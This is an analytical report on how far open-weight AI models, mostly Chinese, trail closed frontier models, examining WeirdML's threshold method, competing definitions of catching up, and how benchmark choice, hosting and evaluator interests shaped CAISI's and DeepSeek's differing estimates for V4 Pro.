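In late May 2026, within days of Epoch AI's four-month estimate, Håvard Tveit Ihle announced a study that found a much longer lag on private benchmarks. Ihle created WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code. The WeirdML team published the study, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. It compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

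### How the clock works

For each benchmark, the team set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. Each data point is the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open model reaching it. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models gave the lag at several thresholds of one benchmark, the team counted them once. This left about 110 data points, and the team drew one smooth curve through the public ones and another through the private ones.

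The 4.3-month lag could be dated to September 2024, when the gap opened, or to January 2025, when it closed. The team dated each lag by the open model's release, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose closed models score 11% in March 2025, 16% in July and 22% in November, and an open model scores 17% in January 2026.

| Threshold | Closed model reaches it | Open model reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
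| 10% | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| 15% | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| 20% | November 2025 | not yet | unknown |

If the analyst dates each lag by the closed model's release, the chart shows ten months for March, six for July and no figure for November. A gap that opened in July can't have lasted more than six months by January, and that limit alone makes followers seem to be speeding up. A chart built this way leaves out gaps that are still open, which are often the long ones, so it tends to slope downwards as it nears the present.

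Dating each lag by the open model avoids this. Both lags then fall in January 2026 and average eight months. The November gap will get the date of whichever later model closes it, so leaving it out does not distort the January figure.

The drawback is that a new model can be assigned a long lag for closing an old gap. In the example, the open model beats the July model, which led until November. By Epoch AI's stricter rule, the open model is two months behind rather than eight.

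A reader pointed out in the comments that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, had a data point of ten months on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, although the earliest closed model the reader listed ahead of it dated from July 2025. Ihle agreed that Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind. The data point measured a gap that had lasted about ten months before Kimi K2.5 closed it.

The team also says its main result means that the best open models perform like the best closed models of eight to ten months earlier. The method doesn't quite support that, because it measures how long the recently eliminated gaps had lasted, which can be longer than the time between the best open model and its nearest closed equivalent.

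### Why the low point falls at R1

This method almost guarantees a short measured lag soon after a big jump. When R1 came out, o1-preview was only 4.3 months old, so no gap it had opened could measure longer than that, however much of its advance R1 failed to match. Later models reached the thresholds that R1 missed, with longer lags.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (August 2025) used only the WeirdML benchmark and found that R1 had not caught up with the closed reasoning models. The updated R1 of May 2025 came closer but still fell short of o1, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only drew roughly level with DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched its advance on WeirdML, so any that did so later would have a lag of more than eleven months. Part of the widening after January 2025 therefore comes from the time open models needed to match the harder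 part of that same advance.

A gap left over from September 2024 can't explain all of the widening, because it would have reached 16 months by January 2026. The average gap of eight to ten months in early 2026 probably reflects many gaps that opened in the spring and summer of 2025, so open developers were also slow to match at least some of the closed models that followed o1.

The public and private groups have no benchmarks in common, and the team takes their similar curves as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. But the groups share models and release dates, so the curves are not independent. The short interval between o1-preview and R1 lowers both at the same point. The team also repeated the analysis with only Chinese open models. The results were almost the same from July 2024 onward, but the lag was notably longer before then, when Meta had not yet released Llama 3.1.

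On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, yaroslavvb found no widening between R1 and June 2026. One reason is that the analysis records a single lag for each model, at the model's own level, and ignores the older gaps the model closes on the way. Another is the mix of tests. Dborin's average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat while the coding lags fell sharply, so lags on the other tests must have grown on average. The gap may have widened on many kinds of task even if a combined or coding-heavy index does not show it.

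### Weak points in the data

The method works properly only if every benchmark has results for every important model, and few do. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the first model on record would still have been first if the missing models had been tested. The team overruled some of these judgements, always to accept a data point that Opus had rejected. The reasons are public, but the judgements can't be checked against results that don't exist.

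Missing results matter most at the recent end of the curve. The reader who asked about Kimi K2.5 also noted that it was the last Chinese model to take the official ARC-AGI-2 test, and that METR had tested no Chinese model since a Kimi K2 model from November 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured a score of 46% on ARC-AGI-2 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026. Ihle left that score out because CAISI had run the test under different conditions. Ihle agreed that an official score at about that level would have added lags of about five months behind closed models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind older ones. Ihle had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than the available results showed. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's own comparison also shows the gap widening.

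The scores vary in quality. Opus's audit for the study found that only six of the 17 benchmarks had comparable scores from a single independent evaluator. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own reports. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team added five open models by hand from public or self-reported figures, and every open-model crossing on that test comes from those five. If developers' figures are too high, the estimated public lag is too short.

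On private benchmarks, the likely errors overstate the lag. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and has access to most of them. The organisers of ARC-AGI send its puzzles to commercial APIs during testing, which could expose the puzzles to the developers of closed models. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, each in two versions, make up half of the private benchmarks. The true difference between public and private lags may therefore be smaller than the study suggests.

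The side with more models tested is more likely to reach a threshold by chance. Suppose five closed models and one open model are all slightly too weak to reach a threshold, but each has a one in five chance of reaching it anyway. The chance that at least one closed model does so is 67%, against 20% for the open model. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, so some gaps are measured from too early a date. The team acknowledges this bias but did not correct for it.

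Faulty hosting can also lower open models' benchmark scores. To keep their questions secret, the organisers of private benchmarks often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the same weights. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off. The setting for how long gpt-oss should reason was lost before it reached one host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established Qwen model. Epoch AI counted technical failures as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids in its published results, so the usual effect should be smaller.

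Moonshot, which has a commercial interest in the question, reached a similar conclusion in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026). The company reports widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, and traces many of the odd scores to incorrect settings. A loss of two or three points can have a large effect on a study based on thresholds. If it leaves an open model just below a threshold, the measured lag keeps growing until the next open model arrives, perhaps months later. But hosting could explain a widening gap only if it had become worse over time, or if its faults had come to affect the results more.

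The evidence is weakest for 2023. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are partly self-reported, and the study includes older tests such as MMLU mainly to cover those years. The WeirdML team tested old models, but it could go back only to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the first that could accept enough text for the benchmark. Open models took more than a year to match that version on WeirdML. The lag may well have widened after R1 and still be shorter than it was in much of the pretraining era, but the study can't settle that comparison.

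### What paying customers may add

The WeirdML team suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the gap in real work is larger than even the private tests show. Developers of all kinds train on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. It adds that the big closed labs probably have more varied data, more business customers to tell them what fails, and less reason to concentrate on test scores.

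In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert describes how closed developers could widen the gap by using online reinforcement learning, which would train a model directly on feedback from its users. A company with millions of paying users would have much more of this feedback than a developer whose model runs mostly on other people's computers.

This is a plausible reason for the gap to grow, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some of the private results may also be unrepresentative. In April, Lambert said that open models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but did unexpectedly well on countless other tests.

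Some Chinese developers shared the concern, including Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and is its chief scientist. At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Tang said that people excited by China's open releases might think its models had overtaken America's, but that "our gap might still be widening". Tang explained, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), that most American models are closed, so success among open models is weak evidence of how close China is to the leaders. Tang gave no measurement, but the founder of a company that had just gone public had little to gain from saying this.

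Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen, pointed to computing power. Lin thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much, and that OpenAI and others spent a large share of it on research for the next generation. Delivering existing products used up most of Alibaba's computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more confident about catching up. Yao said Chinese teams can usually work out a method within months once someone has proved that it works, but too few of them attempt something unproven. Yao's account fits a lag that grows when the leaders find a new method and shrinks afterwards.

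### New models since May

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, after the study appeared. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ihle, who called it the clear new best open model on WeirdML, although it ranked 16th overall, and said the GLM models were improving faster than expected. Mowshowitz had come to think the gap was large and growing, but wrote that GLM-5.2 undid "a good chunk of that". Tang had also become more optimistic, and predicted that Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026.

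Kimi K3 followed in July. Interconnects called it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since R1, which would leave the gap narrowest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* instead estimated the lag at four months or more, and probably six, the lowest yet. Mowshowitz put R1 about eight months behind, because it had quickly matched some of the leaders' key abilities but not the rest. That estimate is a judgement of R1's overall quality, while the 4.3-month figure comes from tests on which R1 equalled o1-preview.

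Later measurements have not settled whether the gap has widened. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release was about half of R1's on the same index. Lags are longer on narrower tests. In September, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly, a test on which the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. In October, it estimated about the same lag for cybersecurity. Both figures fall between R1's 4.3 months and the eight to ten months that the WeirdML team found on private benchmarks, but they come from different tests and count the lag differently.

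## How the definition of catching up changes the number of months

Some of the disagreement over the lag has nothing to do with the models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Soon afterwards scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 months behind the American frontier, or 6.1 months, and that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. All three can be right. They come from two indexes, and on each index the answer also depends on the rule for counting:

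| Rule | Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3's lag on the ECI | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the nearest leader above it to the announcement | 1.2 months | 4.4 months | When did the frontier pass this level? |
| From the nearest leader above it to the release of the weights | 1.6 months | 4.7 months | How long was this level available only in closed models? |
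| From the nearest leader below it to the announcement | 1.6 months | 5.3 months | How long did it take to beat that leader? |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months | How far behind are Chinese models in general? |
| Forecast, from the launch of Mythos Preview | not given | 11 months | How long will a match for that model take? |

The figures are scaling01's except in the second row, which moves the end date of the first row from 16 to 27 July.

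### The announcement or the weights

Moonshot sold access to K3 from the day it announced the model, but Interconnects reported that the weights would not be released until 27 July, 11 days later. Epoch AI measures the lag to the announcement, while Raschka measures it to the day the weights become public. The 11-day difference is small for a lag of five months, but it adds almost a third to a lag of 37 days.

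The same thing happened with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Its nearest equal was Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers could first use it and 64 days behind when they could download it.

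A customer comparing prices needs the date a model was announced, while a hospital preparing for attackers who can remove the model's safeguards needs the later date when its weights were published. This choice affects recent lags more than older ones, because Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B and R1 on the day they announced them.

### The leader above, the leader below, or a line

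The Decoder reported that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, between Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. The top score was never exactly 57, so K3's lag depends on which of the two it is measured from. K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and 49 days after Opus 4.8. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February.

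Scaling01 treats the two dates as an underestimate and an overestimate. For models that people could use, the release date of the nearest leader above K3 gives an exact answer. People outside the laboratories first had a better model than K3 on this index on 9 June. Raschka and yaroslavvb count this way, as does Epoch AI under its stricter rule. Scaling01 gets its central estimates of 1.5 and 5.3 months by interpolating between the neighbours, which assumes that capability rose steadily between releases. That may be roughly true inside a laboratory, but outsiders get the whole improvement when the new model is released.

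The difference between the two rules is the time between two record-setting releases, which for K3 was 12 days on one index and 28 on the other. This gap used to be much longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no later model has led for even a third as long. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.3, just short of GPT-4's 126.2, so its lag was 14.8 months. One more point would have placed it above GPT-4 and just below Claude 3 Opus, and cut its lag to 3.3 months. A small error in a score could therefore change a lag from the pretraining era by almost a year.

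Scaling01 prefers to fit one trend line to record-setting American models and another to record-setting Chinese models, and to measure the time between the lines. This treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing, but the result depends on the type of curve, and the lines smooth over real breaks in the trend. K3 scored higher than expected from earlier Chinese models, so its lag is longer when measured between the lines than when calculated from its own score. The lines describe a typical Chinese model of July 2026, which is useful for planning but is not a measurement of K3. If the lines are extended into the future, they eventually cross on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

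### What K3's later score changed

Scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, calculated from the few results then available. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, K3's score had risen to 157.3. It was still between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change, but the interpolated estimate fell from 5.3 months to about 4.9.

Estimates based on a trend line are more sensitive to score revisions. If the line rises 14 points a year, a revision of 1.8 points changes the estimate by about a month and a half. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passes K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3's announcement. This figure measures the distance from K3's score to one line, so it does not directly replace scaling01's 6.1 months, which measures the distance between two lines.

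The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the release dates of the neighbouring models, so it is not a margin of error. The 90% interval for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. With the leaders' scores held fixed, the bottom of that interval gives a lag of 7.1 months and the top gives 2.8. Holding those scores fixed somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because errors in the top models' scores tend to be correlated. The uncertainty is still probably wider than the one month between the neighbouring releases.

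### When a near miss counts as a match

Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China treats models as level if their scores are within one point of each other. K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag is 4.4 months. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two models would have counted as level, and its lag would have been 2.8 months, because GPT-5.4 Pro led the index until 23 April.

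Any fixed margin, including Epoch AI's 5% rule, creates a sharp cutoff of this kind. The choice of definition should depend on which mistake would do more harm. Counting plausible ties makes sense for someone who needs to know whether an open-weight model might already be as capable as a particular closed one. Requiring a higher score is better for a best estimate of the gap between them.

### The lag at release and the lag today

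K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 by 3 December because no better open-weight model had arrived. When the next record arrives, the lag can fall by months in a day. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 7.9 months behind the frontier by 15 July 2026, and K3 cut the open-weight lag to 4.4 months the next day. If a new open-weight record comes every two months, the average lag over all days is about a month longer than the average on release days. The daily average describes what a user of open models experiences, and the release-day lag is better for judging what a developer has achieved.

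The lag also depends on whose models are measured, as Raschka's estimate for Amazon Ergo shows. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached the same level. Ergo scored 323 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the best result for an American open-weight model, but K3.1 Pro was already available with a score of 337. On that day, open-weight models as a group were 91 days behind. The 175 days measure the lag of Amazon, or of American open-weight developers, and are a poor guide to how soon a capability becomes available to everyone.

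The result also depends on which model counts as the leader. By scaling01's count, K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published with K3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. By a simple majority of those tests, Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI's newest model but not with Anthropic's, which was the leading model at the time.

### How long a match for the current leader will take

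Adding a stronger leader doesn't change the backward-looking lag of a model that scores far below it. Scaling01 put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, well above K3, by converting from Anthropic's own version of the scale. Including Mythos Preview affects only the forward-looking lag, so K3's backward-looking lag stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The fitted line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The 90% band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The wait is 7.7 months if counted from the day Moonshot announced K3, more than three months after the leader's launch.

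Lines fitted to individual companies give earlier dates of 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai, both less than nine months after the launch. These central forecasts conflict with the national one, because China will have matched Mythos Preview as soon as any Chinese company does. The difference shows how much the forecast depends on which past releases the line is fitted to.

Epoch AI's September revision raised K3's score by 1.8 points, but this does not bring the catch-up date closer. The revision also raised Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considered nearly equal to Mythos Preview, from 160 to 162.5, so the gap grew slightly.

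Later results on the Progress Index suggest that 11 months may be too long. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level on that index, and its weights came out 148 days (4.9 months) after Fable 5, which is an observed lag rather than a forecast. But K3's lag was also shorter on the Progress Index than on the ECI, so matching a model on one does not guarantee matching it on the other.

### Comparing the pretraining and reasoning eras

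A comparison across eras is fair only if the rule, the index and the group of followers stay the same. Three well-known open-weight models allow one. The ECI columns use Epoch AI's September scores and announcement dates, and the last column converts Raschka's release-day lags into months:

| Open-weight model | ECI, from the leader above | ECI, from the leader below | Progress Index, from the leader above |
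|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Comparisons within each column are sound, but the columns give different results. Between R1 and K3, the lag quadrupled by the first rule, grew by a month by the second, and fell on the Progress Index. R1 is the most sensitive of the three models to the choice of rule because its ECI score lies between those of o1-mini, which was four months old, and the full o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1. R1 was therefore four months behind if the lag is measured from o1-mini, which it had passed, and one month behind if it is measured from o1, which it had not yet reached.

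Llama 3.1-405B also makes the lag in the pretraining era look short. The day before its release, the best open-weight model on the ECI was Qwen2-72B, and it was 16.3 months behind. Comparing one release from each era can therefore suggest that the lag shrank or grew, depending on the release chosen. A daily average is safer if it is calculated separately for each era using the same rule. Epoch AI's averages from October 2025 and May 2026 don't meet these conditions.

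The intervals that Cloutier and colleagues measured are comparable with one another because each starts from a chosen leader's release. The 11-month forecast for Mythos Preview starts the same way, so it can be compared with them, although it comes from another index and covers only Chinese models. Raschka's lags are not comparable with these figures. Almost all of the apparent eightfold speedup from 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64 days for K3.1 Pro comes from changing the definition of catching up.

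## How the choice of benchmarks changes the number of months

Even with an agreed definition, the lag depends on the choice of tests. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro. Its published scores were level with those of American models about two months old. A week later CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old.

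CAISI derived the two-month lag from DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek's own estimate was longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and puts it about three to six months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, the model came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. These figures are not far from the seven-month American lead cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

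Indexes from outside DeepSeek and the US government also give both answers:

| Basis | V4 Pro's lag at release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI reads them | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as calculated by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, counted from GPT-5 | 8.6 months |

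The last row counts from GPT-5 because V4 Pro scored less than a point below it on that index.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. The list has nine benchmarks in five domains, and each domain counts for a fifth of the result. CAISI describes two benchmarks as held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the questions. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other is an unpublished set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

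| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
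| Average of three mathematics contests | 20% | 98% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results using a form of item response theory, applied to individual tasks rather than benchmark averages. It rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260, Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies them by 3^(460/200), or about 12. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which makes the multiplier about 14.

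The factor of 12 applies to the odds of success on a single task. The odds calculated from the overall scores in the table differ by less, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's overall odds are only about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving one task, 50% on another and 90% on a third. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives GPT-5.5 chances of 57%, 92% and 99%, a gain of 47 percentage points on the hardest task but only nine on the easiest. V4 Pro averages 50% and GPT-5.5 averages 83%, so their overall odds differ by a factor of about five.

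### Three tests decide the verdict

Brand and Lambert attribute V4 Pro's low rating to the cybersecurity test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI's scores support this. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, so V4 Pro was level with a model about two months old, as DeepSeek's scores suggest. On the three they name, V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. Anyone with CAISI's data could report a lag of two months, or a much longer one, by choosing which tests to count.

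These three tests make up a third of the list but carry half the weight, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each. GPT-5.5's average score is 20 points higher than V4 Pro's with CAISI's weights, and would be 14 points higher if all nine tests counted equally.

Weighting by domain has a good justification, however, because the three mathematics contests measure nearly the same skill, and counting each in full would reward a model three times for it. Epoch AI's method has this weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. CAISI's weights prevent that, but they make the result depend heavily on a few single tests. No set of weights is neutral, because the right ones depend on what someone wants to use the model for.

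Brand and Lambert also point to weaknesses in the three scores. CAISI gave V4 Pro only part of the cybersecurity test and estimated the full score statistically. It scored ARC-AGI-2 by a different method from the public leaderboard, and PortBench is private. But the estimated cybersecurity score explains only part of V4 Pro's gap with Opus 4.6, which averages 7.7 points with the cybersecurity domain and 6.1 without it. Because CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 the same way for every model, its choice of method affects comparisons with the leaderboard more than comparisons within its own table.

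### Training towards public tests

V4 Pro's results may be uneven because DeepSeek trained it, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If the benchmark's questions leak into the training data, or a developer trains on close imitations, the model's score rises more than its general ability.

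Lambert assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals because they want to appear close behind, but he calls it naive to credit their progress to this alone. Closed models can also look better on tests than in use. Lambert's example is Google's Gemini 3, which had outstanding scores but mattered little in the market for agents.

CAISI's results only partly fit this explanation. V4 Pro did badly on both held-out tests, as expected. But it did just as badly in cybersecurity, where the tasks come from a university's training platform and CAISI does not describe them as held out. It also did well on FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests, although DeepSeek left all four out of its own report. These four are public, so DeepSeek may still have trained on them. The kind of task seems to matter, as well as whether the questions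 are secret.

### Tests that are nearly solved

Another explanation is that a test can be too easy to show the difference. In DeepSeek's own table, V4 Pro scored 95% on the February 2026 round of the HMMT mathematics contest, and GPT-5.4 scored 98%. On Apex, a harder set of problems, V4 Pro scored 38%, GPT-5.4 scored 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%. A reader who saw only the HMMT scores would think V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 were nearly equal at mathematics.

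A lag in months is also unreliable on nearly solved tests, where the best score rises slowly because little is left to gain. If the best score rises by 40 points a year, an error of one point in the follower's score changes its lag by nine days. At two points a year, the same error changes the lag by six months.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks. They divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected random error, and called a benchmark saturated when the result was small. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, since random error is smaller on them.

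The ranking of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29, which depends on a cautious assumption. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions when calculating the error, so a test with 400 questions counted as if it had 20. With the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same saturation grade.

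Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample had only four private tests, too few to settle the point. Saturation is also a different question from the one DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about, because a private test that no longer separates the top five models can still show that a follower has prepared less well for unfamiliar questions.

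### The tools around the model

A model's score depends on how the evaluator runs it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that asks models to fix faults in real software, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. The gap between the two models was 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and 5 points in CAISI's. Secret questions can't be the cause, because both used the same public benchmark.

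CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. DeepSeek used its own software and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a simple standard agent and limited each attempt to 500,000 tokens, counted by a weighted formula. A fixed token limit hurts a model more if it needs more text to reach an answer, but CAISI did not publish a comparison showing whether V4 Pro lost points this way.

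Brand and Lambert think that simple setups like this understate what models can do. Developers train their models to work inside particular products, such as Claude Code, and a fair test of the frontier would use the tools each model was trained to use. This could raise the scores of both closed and open models, so it is unclear whether the measured lag would grow or shrink. Brand and Lambert also disagree about the true gap, which Brand believes is smaller than Lambert does.

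Faulty hosting is a less likely explanation for V4 Pro's result. CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and the model's 90% on GPQA Diamond matched DeepSeek's figure. That match rules out serious errors on short questions, but it is weaker evidence that the hosting worked properly on tasks with hundreds of steps, where a fault in how the software returns tool results to the model might first appear.

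### The evaluator's interests

Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, so they have to trust the organisation that ran them. As of May, CAISI had not published a detailed description of PortBench, so nobody else could judge whether its tasks were fair or typical of real work. One of CAISI's charts also gives reason for suspicion, because it shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside a selection from CAISI's list on which V4 Pro lags. The eight-month estimate avoids this problem because it uses the whole list.

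CAISI is part of the US government, and the United States is competing with China in AI. When CAISI published an earlier assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre has also been unstable. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that one head of CAISI had lost the job in April after four days, and that the next had resigned in July. He also asked about news reports that CAISI's model assessments had been blocked. If officials can choose which assessments to publish, the published ones may be unrepresentative.

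Still, CAISI has published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek also has an interest in its own scores, and its private tests are no easier to check. In one, human judges compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks without knowing which model was which, and V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the time. Epoch AI's score for V4 Pro supports CAISI's verdict better than anything CAISI or DeepSeek could say about its own work.

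Critics have a stronger case about the trend. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed about the same. Brand and Lambert cite a chart based on Epoch AI's index in which the open-weight lag has stayed between three and seven months since R1. Part of this disagreement may be about units, since CAISI's chart shows the gap in ratings, not months.

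Some later measures are more favourable to China. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of the evaluator Arena. K3 had also beaten the newest American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (the visible part of a website or app). Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor guide to difficult work whose quality is hard to see. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. This percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leading score was rising. Neither result contradicts CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro, an older model than K3.

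### Why no single test covers both eras

Comparing the lag in 2023 and 2026 is also difficult because no single test works for both years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the examples of o1 and o3, which would both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and of GPT-2 and the much weaker original GPT, which would both score zero on FrontierMath. Any comparison of the two eras therefore has to combine results from different tests.

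Epoch AI's statistical method for combining benchmarks relies on sparse data. The original version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It probably also overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had yet done well on them. That would overrate the first models that did, which are usually closed, and make the latest score gaps look too wide.

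Cloutier and colleagues chose separate tests for each era based on personal taste and popularity, and kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known faults because it defined the reasoning era. CAISI fixes its list in advance, which leaves less room for judgement, but a list fixed in 2023 could not have included tests for the agents of 2026, because nobody had written them yet.

The main sources of error affect the two eras differently:

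| Source of error | Pretraining-era lag | Reasoning-era lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that are nearly solved | Too short, especially in 2024 | Too short where such tests remain in use |
| Tests that are too hard for the models | Erratic, because luck decides the order | Little effect |
| Followers training towards public tests | Too short by an unknown amount | Too short by up to about four months |
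| Simple agent software and faulty hosting | Little effect | Too long if open models suffer more |
| Heavy weight on followers' weak subjects | Unknown | Too long, as critics argue for V4 Pro |

The four months come from the difference between the public and private averages in the WeirdML team's study. There is too little evidence from 2023 for a similar estimate. Training towards tests probably shortens the recent figures more than those for 2023, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses the same kind of task as benchmarks. If so, a comparison based only on public tests makes the lag seem to have shrunk more, or grown less, than it did. Comparing public results from 2023 with private results from 2026 has the opposite effect, and could make the lag seem to have grown even if it hadn't changed.

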